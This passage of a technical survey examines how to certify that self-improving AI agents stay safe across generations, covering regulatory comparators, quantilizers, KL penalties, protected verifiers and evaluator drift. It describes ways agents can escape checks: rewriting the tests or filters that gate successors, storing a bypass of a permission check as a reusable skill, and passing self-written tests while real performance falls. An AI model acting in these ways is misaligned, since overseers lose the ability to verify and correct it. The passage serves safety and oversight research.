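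Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before using such a gate. They also doubt that an automated gate can limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. Instead, they suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automated approval in between.

### What medical regulators use as the comparator

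The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI devices submit a plan for future updates. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, manufacturers can make those updates without a new application each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends comparing each newly modified device with both the original device and the last modified version. It also recommends that the benefit-risk assessment compare the unmodified device with versions that each include one planned change, and then consider the cumulative effect of all the changes.

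A stricter rule applies to a new application under the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. A device that includes those changes can serve as the comparator once FDA has cleared it. The 2024 guidance cites section 515C(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act for this rule. In the current edition of the guidance, issued in August 2025 (FDA, 2025), an update plan still consists of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

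Holding the comparator fixed keeps small losses from adding up between clearances. They can still add up from one clearance to the next, because the comparator moves after a finding of substantial equivalence, a weaker condition than the proven superiority a benchmark requires.

China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, also uses a comparator that stays fixed between reviews. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that a manufacturer must apply again if an update from new training data performs significantly differently from the last registered version. Otherwise, the manufacturer can handle the update through its own quality system. Such a rule can miss a real loss in performance, because a small test rarely finds a statistically significant difference. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the update is not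 worse by more than a set margin, so a small sample makes approval harder.

### Frozen originals in studies of AI agents

Several studies from 2026 keep an unchanged copy of the original agent, mainly to measure how far a chain has moved from it. Their gates still compare each candidate with its parent or another recent version.

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used distance from the initial model as part of their stopping rule. They had an 8-billion-parameter language model revise its work on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles per task. After each cycle they computed a drift index from changes in the meaning, vocabulary, format and distribution of the answers relative to the initial model, and they stopped the run if the index exceeded 0.44. They chose this baseline so that noisy changes between neighbouring cycles would not mask a long-term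 trend.

The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 in the three subjects, and quality improved by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. However, the stopping rule helps to keep the index low, and Sahoo and colleagues did not run comparisons with drift measured from the parent or with no monitoring. The experiment therefore does not show that the choice of reference made a difference. The index also counts improvements as drift, such as an answer that changes from wrong to right. And as they acknowledge, staying close to the initial model is no sign of safety if that model already has bad goals.

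The reported convergence figures conflict. One passage gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% but the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. Another passage gives 91.5%, the summary table gives 91.0%, and a figure caption lists 72.5% of tasks as failing to converge within 20 cycles. So it is unclear whether most runs converged or were still changing when they stopped.

A direct comparison with the original can also reveal losses that an average hides. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 evolved agents with their unchanged originals, running each agent eight times on every task. The evolved agents came from four methods of rewriting the software around a language model, each applied to two such systems on a banking benchmark and a coding benchmark. The average success rate rose for 11 of the 16 and fell for five. None of the five fell by more than about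 two standard errors, based on the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence of real decline.

Each of the 16 agents solved some tasks that its original had failed in all eight attempts, and failed every attempt at some tasks that its original had solved. One agent gained 13 tasks and lost ten in this way, while its success rate rose by 5.2 percentage points.

Part of that turnover is due to chance. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If researchers evaluated the same unchanged agent twice, about half of such tasks would count as solved in one evaluation and unsolved in the other. Researchers therefore need to run the original again to measure how many tasks appear lost by chance alone.

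Wang and colleagues also built a method, AGE, that makes limited use of the original. It picks the highest-scoring agent to improve next and breaks ties by choosing the one that does worse than the original on the fewest tasks. AGE accepts a new version only if it beats its parent's score, or matches it at a lower cost. Compared with the method it was based on, AGE lost fewer of the original's tasks in three of the four settings and the same number in the fourth. It had a higher success rate in all four. But AGE changed four parts of that method at once, so the comparison with the original may have contributed little to the improvement.

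Rescoring the original agent shows how large the noise can be. In *Trace Evolution Bench*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an unchanged agent attempt the same 40 coding tasks four times in each of three series. Its success rate varied by 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 percentage points within the three series, respectively. The researchers therefore subtract the change in the unchanged agent's score from each evolving agent's gain, and count the remainder as improvement only if it exceeds the range of the unchanged agent's four scores.

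With one language model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, seven of nine evolving agents met this standard. With two others, three of the 15 agents with a comparable starting score did. The standard is not very strict, because the remainder combines four noisy scores. If a method had no effect and the errors were independent and normal, the remainder would still exceed the range about 15% of the time, which is one or two of the nine agents and about two of the 15. The DeepSeek result is well above this, although agents in the same series share a baseline, so their results are not independent. The results for the other models are close to what chance would produce.

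The gate in those experiments accepted any update that did at least as well as the current agent on 20 validation tasks, without comparing it to the original. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a somewhat broader test. An update has to improve results on the current batch of tasks without lowering them on several recent batches. After each pass through the training tasks, the system keeps whichever accepted version scores highest on a separate validation set. These checks guard against forgetting recent tasks and can restore an earlier version, but they do not require any version to stay within a set distance of the original.

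Wang and colleagues also accepted or rejected versions on 19 or 20 validation tasks, with one attempt at each. A gate this small would not be a certificate even if it added the original as a reference. With 20 pairs and a failure probability of 0.01, Hoeffding's half-width is 0.68, far above any useful tolerance.

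## What changes when the certified property is mild choice

An agent can lose a restraint such as mild choice while every average score holds steady or rises. If generation 0 picks at random among its better actions and generation 50 always takes the one it ranks first, generation 50 may well do better on every test task. To certify that a successor still chooses mildly, an agent has to compare how likely each action is under the successor and under a reference. These probabilities do not accumulate across generations the way score losses do.

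### Quantilizers and their cost bound

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a safer alternative to a maximizer. It uses a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary behavior, such as a human's. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top ones until their probabilities under D add up to q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities. With q = 0.1, it takes a random action from the best tenth of what the human might do. With q = 1, it samples from D, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions possible under D.

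The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under the base, so their probabilities have to grow by a factor of 1/q to add up to 1. No action Q(a) of the quantilizer is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as under the base:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this as Lemma 4. Multiplying both sides by a cost that is never negative, and adding over all actions, gives

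expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D)/q.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the limit as 10 times the base's harm for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The limit holds for every such harm, so nobody has to know in advance what could go wrong. If the base causes a disaster with probability one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer causes it with probability at most one in 100,000. No choice rule that respects the limit achieves higher expected utility.

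The bound covers only costs, not the benefits that may have made the base acceptable. Suppose the utility function misses 100 units of harm from each action in one tenth of the base, and 100 units of good from each action in another tenth. The base breaks even on average, but a 0.1-quantilizer that happens to rank the harmful tenth first loses 100 units every time. Carey found that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the utility function can overrate actions without limit but underrate them only by a bounded amount. If it can do both without limit, only imitating the base has any guarantee.

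A trained quantilizer is also only an approximation. Carey trained some on recorded play in three simulated tasks with a misleading reward. They earned a better true score than agents that maximized the reward, but only one, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation. Carey names two sources of error that the theory leaves out. The agents saw only samples from the base, and they learned the quantilizer's distribution only roughly. A successor trained this way could have the same errors.

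### How a mild agent could build a maximizer

Quantilization limits how hard an agent searches for its own next action. If that action is to build another agent, the rule doesn't require the new agent to be mild. MIRI raised a similar objection to agents that only aim for a good enough result, since building a maximizer is an effective way to achieve that result. But MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if the base distribution gives that action very low probability.

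How far this helps depends on the base. If the base builds a maximizer with probability one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does so with probability at most one in 100,000. But suppose the base builds a maximizer 1% of the time and another quantilizer 1% of the time. If the maximizer has higher expected utility, it may rank in the top tenth while the quantilizer does not. In that case, the agent builds a maximizer 10% of the time and never builds a quantilizer. An agent in a self-certifying chain builds successors as part of its work, so building one can hardly be rare in its base.

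*Embedded Agency* (2019) concludes that quantilization is unlikely to "tile", because a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its choice rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. The successor's choice rule therefore needs its own certificate.

That certificate has to state what counts as one action. If an agent quantilizes three decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base. If the harms of separate decisions add up, the expected total is still at most 10 times the base's. If the harm comes from the combination, such as three harmless-looking edits that together disable a safeguard, the expected harm can reach 1,000 times the base's. Treating the agent's whole plan as a single action keeps the limit at 10 times even then.

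### Probability ratios multiply

The bound for a chain follows from the definition alone. Let Pₖ(a) be the probability that generation k takes action a, and suppose each generation uses its parent's behaviour as its base. Then Pₖ(a) ≤ Pₖ₋₁(a)/q at every step, and after n generations

Pₙ(a) ≤ P₀(a)/qⁿ.

For q = 0.1, the factor is 10 after one generation, 100 after two and 1,000 after three.

A chain can reach this limit exactly. If every generation ranks actions in the same way, generation 1 chooses from the best tenth of generation 0's actions and generation 2 from the best tenth of those. Generation 3 then chooses from the best thousandth of generation 0's actions, just like a single quantilizer with q = 0.001. If the highest-ranked action is disastrous and generation 0 takes it with probability one in a million, generation 6 takes it every time.

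Each of these generations is a perfect 0.1-quantilizer relative to its parent, so all of them would pass a test against the parent, even with unlimited data, zero tolerance and no false certificates. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, and that the agent may then fail all at once. When each generation quantilizes its parent's behaviour, the effective q falls at every step without anyone deciding to lower it.

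If every generation uses generation 0's behaviour as its base, the factor stays at 10 however long the chain gets. But if generation 8 ranks actions differently from generation 7, their best tenths may not overlap, and the ratio between them would then be infinite. Both generations are still within a factor of 10 of generation 0, so a test of generation 8 against generation 7 would reject a harmless change.

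For the total factor to stay at 10 over 50 generations, each parent test could allow a factor of only 10^(1/50), or about 1.047. A quantilizer with that factor has q = 0.955, so it discards only the worst 4.5% of its parent's actions.

The fixed base limits how much selection the chain can ever apply. A factor of 10 amounts to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that such a gain is small relative to the safety lost, and that larger models, trained for longer, would probably do better. Successors can still improve by ranking the same actions more accurately, but actions that the original almost never takes remain very unlikely. Replacing the base with a more capable model would remove that limit but weaken the guarantee, since a very capable agent's actions are riskier to begin with.

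### Total variation and KL divergence

Other measures of the distance between two agents' behaviour accumulate differently. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two agents assign to the same event. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from generation 0 to generation n is at most the sum of the distances between successive generations. Fifty steps of 0.02 can add up to 1, the maximum, just as fifty tolerances can add up to the full range of a score.

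A small total variation distance between a successor and the original does little to limit rare disasters. With a limit of 0.02, a successor could still cause, 2% of the time, a disaster that the original never causes. A quantilizer built on the original could not, because it can raise the original's probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor, and here that probability is zero.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the probability ratio between the successor and the reference, taken over the successor's actions. It does not obey the triangle inequality, so small divergences between neighbours can conceal a large one from the original. Suppose an action is a number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference between their means. If the mean moves by 0.2 in each generation, every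 step has a divergence of

0.2²/2 = 0.02.

After 50 generations the mean has moved by 10, so the divergence from the original is 10²/2 = 50, whereas the divergences between successive generations add up to only 1.

The divergence from the original grows with n² here because the shifts add up before they are squared. A number above 5 comes up about once in 3.5 million draws under generation 0, and a number below 5 is equally rare under generation 50. Keeping the divergence from the original at 0.02 over these 50 generations would limit each step to a divergence of 0.000008.

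Some chains behave differently. When each generation quantilizes its parent's behaviour with the same ranking, the divergence from the original grows linearly, reaching n ln(1/q) after n generations. If there are infinitely many actions, two steps with small divergences can produce an infinite divergence from the original, because the second step can favour actions that were far rarer under the original than under the parent.

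| Measure | Limit in each test | After 50 tests against the parent | After a test against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 10 | 10⁵⁰ | 10 |
| Total variation | 0.02 | 1 (the maximum) | 0.02 |
| KL divergence | 0.02 | no general limit; 50 in the normal example | 0.02 |

A limit on the probability ratio also limits KL divergence, since the average logarithm cannot exceed the largest one. A ratio of at most 10 means a divergence of at most 2.3. But a limit on KL divergence does not limit the ratio in any useful way. Suppose a successor takes an action 0.1% of the time that the original takes once in a billion, and otherwise behaves the same. The divergence is only 0.013, even though that action has become a million times as likely. A certificate that limits KL divergence to 0.02 would be true of this successor even with generation 0 as the reference.

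### Resetting the reference during training

Developers of language models face the same choice of reference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model, trained on human preferences, scores the language model's answers. Training raises the score minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. For a reward R(a), the best solution is

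π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(R(a)/β).

Some developers periodically reset the reference to the current model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that, in long training runs, the penalty comes to dominate and the updates shrink. After a reset, the model can keep improving under the same penalty.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what resets do to the limit. If each round reaches its best solution and the reward stays the same, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R(a)/β) again. After k rounds the result is

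πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(kR(a)/β),

which is the solution for a single penalty of β/k against the original model. Ten rounds with a penalty that looks strict allow as much drift as one round with a tenth of that penalty.

The normal-distribution example is a special case of this formula. With a starting distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, a reward equal to the number itself, and β = 5, each round moves the mean by 1/5. After fifty rounds the divergence from the original is 50, although each round ends within a divergence of 0.02 from its own reference.

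Resets can still improve results. Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarize online posts and used a larger reward model to judge true quality. Compared with keeping the reference model fixed, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries by 8 to 16 percentage points for three models and lowered it by half a point for the fourth. Weakening the penalty for departing from the original model did not work as well. To explain the gains, the researchers argue that long rounds of training settle in regions where small changes to the model barely alter its reward and where the reward model is more accurate. On a second set of tasks, resets gained 0.5 points for one model size and lost 0.5 and 3.6 points for the other two. These experiments measured the quality of answers, so they don't show whether the models stayed mild.

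Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of training, retraining the reward model on new preferences as they went. Restarting every round from the original model was robust but limited how far training could optimize. Starting from later models, or from mixtures of earlier and later ones, often failed to undo early exploitation of flaws in the reward model. The penalty also used the starting model as its reference, so the experiments do not show whether the starting point or the reference mattered. Measuring every generation from its parent has the same weakness, because early damage can persist when later rounds build on it.

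### Why a tolerance is unavoidable

A chain of improvements can avoid accumulating losses by requiring every successor to be strictly better than its parent. This doesn't work for a restraint such as mildness, which has to stay the same across generations. If a gate passes a successor only on evidence that it is milder than its parent, a successor exactly as mild as its parent passes with probability at most δ.

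Requiring each generation to be slightly milder would work only for a while. If a chain started with a 0.1-quantilizer and every generation reduced the largest ratio by 1%, the ratio would fall from 10 to 1 in about 230 generations. The agent would then only imitate its base and could not become any milder.

The gate therefore needs a tolerance, and tolerances on ratios multiply across generations. If each certificate allows an action to become 10% more likely than under the parent, 50 true certificates allow it to become 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely as under generation 0. If each generation is instead compared with generation 0, the limit stays at 1.1.

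### What samples can certify

Testing against the original solves the problem of accumulation, but the agent still has to establish the ratio, and samples alone cannot do this. Suppose a successor behaves exactly like the original except that, once in a million decisions, it takes an action that the original takes once in a trillion. The largest ratio is about a million. In 23,000 tests, the successor has a 97.7% chance of never taking that action, in which case its results look just like the original's. For any sample size, a successor's deviation could be too rare to show up, so no finite sample puts an upper limit on the largest ratio without further assumptions.

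The rule of three gives the size of the gap for one named event. If n independent tests produce no bad events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because an event with that rate has a 5% chance of never occurring in n tests. After 23,000 clean tests, that limit is about one in 7,700. If the original's rate is one in a million, the successor's could be 130 times as high.

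Showing that the rate is at most ten in a million takes about 300,000 tests without an event. A successor that matches the original's rate of one in a million has a 26% chance of failing because an event occurs during those tests. The tests also cover only a single event specified in advance, whereas the quantilizer's bound covers every action, including harmful ones that nobody anticipated.

The agent can do better if it can calculate the probability of each action, as a language model can for its own outputs. It draws n actions from the successor and computes the ratio to the original for each. If none exceeds 10, then by the rule of three the successor takes actions with a ratio above 10 at most 3/n of the time, at 95% confidence. Writing η for 3/n, this means that for any event A

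Pₙ(A) ≤ 10 × P₀(A) + η.

This is the quantilizer's bound plus a small allowance, η, and it holds for all events at once. With 23,000 draws, η is 0.00013. A disaster with a base probability of one in a million could then have a probability of 0.00014, nearly all of it from the allowance. Unseen actions remain the weak point even when the probabilities are exact.

If each generation is compared with its parent, both parts of the limit grow. After three generations with a factor of 10 each, the limit is 1,000 × P₀(A) + 111η, because later generations can multiply the allowances of earlier ones. With 23,000 draws in each test, the 111η term alone is more than 1.4%.

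Ordinary maximizing is much easier to detect from samples. The gate can draw 99 fresh actions from the reference, rank them together with the successor's chosen action by the same utility function, and record whether the successor's action ranks first. When the reference is generation 0, an action from generation 0 ranks first 1% of the time, since all 100 actions come from the same distribution. An action from a 0.1-quantilizer of generation 0 ranks first 10% of the time, and a maximizer's action always does.

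This test detects the chain in which each generation quantilizes its parent's behaviour when successors are compared with generation 0. The first successor then wins 10% of the time, the second 63% and the third 95%, so a hundred decisions are enough to detect the change in the second. If each successor is compared with its parent instead, it always wins 10% of the time, and the test never detects a change.

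By Hoeffding's inequality, about 6,600 decisions are enough to estimate the share of wins to within 0.02, with a failure probability of 0.01. But the test depends on the utility function used for ranking, so a successor that maximizes some other goal could win only rarely and look mild. With 99 draws, the test also gives little information about how the successor chooses within the top 1%.

### Limiting the ratio by construction

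An agent doesn't need to estimate the largest ratio if its design already limits that ratio. For example, it can draw ten actions from the original's behaviour and take the best. It can only choose an action that it drew, and by the union bound the chance of drawing a given action at least once is at most ten times its base probability. The ratio is therefore at most 10, whatever the utility function and however rare the action.

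*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) presents a more flexible limit of this kind. The method starts with a safe policy π₀ and an optimized policy π, each of which gives the probability of every action. It replaces each π(a) with the smaller of π(a) and βπ₀(a), then rescales the results to sum to 1. It chooses the cap β from the safe policy's past data so that the expected rate of violations stays near a level the user sets.

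The agent can apply the cap by rejection sampling, which means drawing actions from the safe policy and accepting each with a suitable probability. Rescaling can push the final ratio above β, but never above one divided by the acceptance rate, the share of draws the agent accepts. This holds for any agent that only filters draws from its base policy, since a filter can raise an action's probability only by discarding others. The acceptance rate is an ordinary average, so it can be certified from samples. If the agent accepts 11% of 23,000 draws, then at a failure probability of 0.01, the true rate is at least 10% and no action is more than ten times as likely as under the base policy.

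That calculation applies to one fixed situation. Across many situations, an average of 11% could include a few where the agent accepts one draw in a thousand and the ratio reaches 1,000. Prinster and colleagues' guarantee is also an average over situations, and it assumes that the mix of situations doesn't change. Their method also needs action probabilities that can be computed. In practice, it estimates the largest weight in its safety calculation from samples, so the estimate could still leave out rare actions.

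In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of biomolecular design. Each round trained the model further on feedback from the previous one, but the cap was always set relative to the original safe policy. Without the cap, over 80% of the proposed sequences soon broke the design constraints. With it, the rate stayed under control, and moderate caps slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

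This kind of limit lasts only while every successor keeps the filter and an unchanged copy of the base, but a self-modifying agent can rewrite both.

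## Who runs the test, and whether a bad generation can be caught later

A generation that can rewrite a filter on its own actions can also rewrite the test it gives its successor. Keeping an unchanged copy of the original as the reference doesn't prevent this, because the copy only supplies scores for comparison. Some other agent, the tester, has to draw the tasks, run both the successor and the copy, and apply the gate. Choosing the tester is a separate decision from choosing the reference.

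| Tester | Reference | After a bad generation has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Parent | A successor that is just as bad can pass a correctly run test |
| Parent | Original | The successor usually fails, but only if its bad parent still runs the test correctly |
| Fixed tester outside the chain | Original | The successor faces a sound test, whatever its parent has become |

When the parent runs the test, the value of comparing with the original depends on whether the parent still tests correctly. Suppose generation 12 has lost 0.10 relative to the original but still tests correctly, and generation 13 is identical to it. If the tolerance and half-width are both 0.02, generation 13 passes a comparison with its parent about half the time but almost never passes a comparison with the original. If generation 12 no longer tests correctly, it may approve any successor, whichever reference it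 is supposed to use.

### A chain with two states

In the simplest model, each generation is either good or bad. A good parent hands over to a bad successor with probability δ and otherwise to a good one. A bad parent passes anything, and all its successors are bad. The chance that generation n is good is then

(1 − δ)ⁿ.

This is the product formula again, and at δ = 0.01 it gives 37% after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000. The formula does not include the reference, so using the original as the reference makes no difference once the tester is bad.

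Now suppose a fixed tester outside the chain catches a bad generation and replaces it with a good one with probability c at each step. If bₖ is the chance that generation k is bad, then

bₖ₊₁ = (1 − bₖ)δ + bₖ(1 − c).

The first term covers good generations followed by bad ones, and the second covers bad generations that the tester misses. bₖ converges to δ/(δ + c). For δ = 0.01 and c = 0.9, that is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%.

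| Chance of catching and replacing a bad generation at each step | Chance that generation 100 is bad | Long-run share of bad generations | Average length of a bad spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1 generations |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2 generations |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 10 generations |
| 0.01 | 43% | 50% | 100 generations |
| 0 | 63% | 100% | permanent |

Even a tester that catches only one bad generation in ten at each step makes a large difference. Testing doesn't change the 63% chance that at least one of the first 100 generations is bad, but it shortens bad spells. A tester that catches nine in ten (c = 0.9) reduces the average number of bad generations among the first 100 from 37 to 1.1. If each bad generation has a 10% chance of doing something irreversible, this tester lowers the chance that one does so within 100 generations from about 60% to about 10%.

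An error budget helps prevent a bad generation by giving each generation's test a share of the total allowed error probability. If the shares add up to 0.05, the chance of ever entering the bad state is at most 5%, even if parents do the testing, because only the first false certificate matters. Recovery is most useful when an agent cannot collect the larger samples that such a budget requires.

### What recovery assumes

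The two-state model depends on several assumptions:

- Every handover from a good generation has the same chance δ of going wrong, whatever happened before.
- The outside tester has the same chance of catching a bad generation at every step, however often it has already missed the fault.
- No generation can influence the tester or prevent its own replacement.
- A good replacement is always available, and installing it removes everything that was bad.

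The second assumption is easy to overlook. A tester that catches 90% of bad generations might have a 90% chance of catching each one every time it is tested. Or it might always catch nine kinds of fault out of ten and always miss the tenth. If successors inherit faults of the tenth kind, the chance that the current generation has one rises to about 9% after 100 generations and 63% after 1,000. A trial that showed each bad agent to the testers only once couldn't distinguish between these two kinds of tester.

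Replacing a faulty agent can also fail to remove the fault. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way round a permission check and stores it as a reusable skill. Even after someone removes the original source, later versions may keep using the skill, and models trained on the agent's work may learn the same shortcut. To measure recovery, the paper proposes introducing a fault into a saved agent, letting later updates build on it, then removing the source and testing what remains. After a repair, researchers resume the updates to see whether the fault comes back.

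The safest replacement for a failed agent is a saved copy of the original, but going back to it loses every improvement made since. The simple gate fails so many good agents that a tester that replaced an agent after every failure would need larger samples.

### A flaw that all the tests share

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the test tasks omit the one situation in which some successors misbehave. If the tasks omit it, every test in the chain does too, and a successor that misbehaves only there can pass them all. If the chain is certain to produce such a successor eventually, the total failure probability is at least 2%, however small the error budget. With an error budget of 0.05, the total could be up to about 7%. Cutting the budget to one in a million lowers that limit to just over 2%.

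Repeating the test has the same limit. If a bad successor has a 10% chance of passing each sound test, and there is a 2% chance that the tests share a flaw that always lets it pass, it passes one test with probability 11.8%, two with 3.0% and three with 2.1%. More repetitions bring the probability closer to 2% but never below it.

Lu proved that if a randomized checker gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time on every case, a majority vote of N independent runs is wrong with probability at most exp(−N/18). With 101 runs, that limit is about 0.4%. Lu points out that the bound doesn't apply to correlated calls to a judge, such as a language model that scores answers, and that repeated agreement doesn't establish that a judge is right.

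A second tester lowers the floor only if its flaws differ from the first tester's. If two testers each have a 2% chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.04%. If half of that 2% comes from a common cause, such as the same training data, the chance that both are flawed is at least 1%. Gong and colleagues warn that using different prompts or judges is not enough to make testers independent.

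### A protected verification layer

Wu and colleagues' guarantee requires an outside tester that the chain cannot change. Candidates in the Statistical Gödel Machine may change the model, its training procedure or its task code, but not the protected verification layer, which contains the evaluator, the controls on access to test data, the code that computes certificates, and the record of the remaining error budget.

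The test data and the budget record need protection because an agent could train on the answers if it had access to the data, and could give itself unlimited attempts if it controlled the record. Before a handover, the system also has to check that the two agents are the ones the certificate describes, since a valid certificate is useless if a different agent takes over.

Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the statistical version cannot rewrite its own verifier. A change to the verifier or to what it measures needs a separate argument for its validity, and a certificate issued under the old rule cannot authorize it. The guarantee also assumes that the verifier carries out its rule correctly, since a programming error in it would affect every test.

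*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) takes the stricter position that rewriting the verifier invalidates a run's whole history at once. This seems too strong if someone has kept the old verifier and copies of the earlier agents, because they can repeat the comparisons. Without those copies, nobody can tell whether a later score reflects a better agent or an easier test.

Using parents as testers raises another problem, because a certificate for ordinary tasks doesn't cover the ability to test. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish a trained network from the procedure that produced it. A certificate for the network doesn't cover the procedure, which might produce a worse network on its next run. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) notes that a self-modifying coding agent's own benchmark score can diverge from its descendants' performance.

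A direct check is to start an earlier and a later agent from the same point and compare the improvements they produce. The result can depend on the underlying language model. STOP, a system that improves the program it uses to improve other code, produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Researchers could certify a parent as a tester by giving it successors with known faults and counting how many it passes.

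### Evaluators that drift

Many self-improving systems change their evaluator as they go. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, argues that the quality of the evaluator limits what the whole loop can achieve, which gives developers a reason to improve the evaluator. But once the evaluator changes, scores from different generations are no longer directly comparable.

Gong and colleagues use the term "evaluator drift" for a change in the criteria for judging updates. A stricter judge can make an unchanged agent look more dangerous, and a judge adapted to the agent's own outputs can become too lenient. If developers retrain a judge on outputs it previously approved, its blind spots may get worse with each round.

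Scoring a saved agent with both the old and new versions of the evaluator separates changes in the evaluator from changes in the agents. Suppose generation 10 scored 0.80 under the old evaluator and generation 11 scores 0.84 under the new one, an apparent gain of 0.04. If generation 10 scores 0.87 under the new evaluator, the evaluator has become 0.07 more lenient and generation 11 is 0.03 worse than its parent.

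If each evaluator is compared only with the one before it, small shifts in the standard add up, just as tolerances do. The original evaluator therefore has to be kept, along with the original agent.

Even an evaluator that does not drift can favour bad updates. Gong and colleagues measure this by comparing the average risk of the candidates an evaluator selects with that of all the candidates it evaluated. If two equally likely candidates take harmful actions in 10% and 30% of cases, the average is 20%. An evaluator that always picks the riskier one adds 10 percentage points. Developers can calculate this only if they keep the rejected candidates and test them too.

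When an agent writes its own tests, they can contain the same mistaken assumptions as the agent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a case in which such tests gave favourable results while performance on protected deployment tasks got worse. Rescoring saved agents makes two evaluators comparable, but only evidence from outside the self-improvement loop can establish that either one measures the right thing.

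### What the impossibility results prove

Some 2026 papers prove that a fully general verifier cannot exist, whoever runs it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, treat agents as programs and give a program a true score of 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. They ask for a gate that always reaches a decision, accepts every improvement and rejects everything else. The proof that no such gate exists takes three steps:

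1. Take a parent p with a score of 0.
2. Build a candidate q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q). It outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects q. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
3. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement.

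Letting the gate decide randomly does not help if it must be right at least two thirds of the time on every pair, because a deterministic program could try every possible sequence of coin tosses and choose the more likely answer. Keeping the gate secret makes q harder to build, but q still exists.

None of this rules out statistical certificates, which are allowed to reject some good successors and only have to limit the chance of passing bad ones. Moser and colleagues also show that limiting the running time and the number of candidates restores both properties, because a gate can then run every candidate to its time limit. The trick with q then fails, because running the gate takes longer than any candidate is allowed.

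The recovered guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a chain in which that score rises while the true score falls. The original agent can solve all 100 tasks, but too slowly to score on any. Each new generation solves one more task within the limit and stops solving another. After 50 generations, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 50, and the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 100 to 50.

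Testing against the original would not catch this decline, because every generation also beats the original on the benchmark. The time limit is a flaw that all the tests share. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the decline.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into the next. If the rule breaks a safety property for at least one safe program, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will survive the next step. This follows from Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute.

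Gumbau Mezquita also argues that adding supervisors does not help. A supervisor able to follow everything a general agent does is itself a general agent, so it needs a supervisor too, and the series never ends. But the theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, so it does not apply to a fixed tester outside the chain, although such a tester may still have blind spots.

A further theorem covers tests that use a finite, predetermined set of inputs at each stage. For any such series of tests, there is a chain of agents that behave correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all others, so they pass every time. This construction works only if the inputs are predictable. Random tasks drawn from a wide range after the successor is fixed would expose such an agent almost immediately, though they could still miss a rare violation.

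Gumbau Mezquita lists helpful restrictions and their drawbacks. Allowing only a small, fixed set of modifications can make safety decidable again, but it rules out some self-improvement. Pausing after each modification until testing is complete prevents an untested agent from acting, but it makes the system unavailable during the test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise points out that general results of this kind describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

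The conflict between safety and continued progress also has a statistical version. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studied gates that classify each proposed change as safe or unsafe from a set of measured features. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in these features, then under a further condition on the overlap, the chance of accepting a safe change is at most

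C × δₙ^β,

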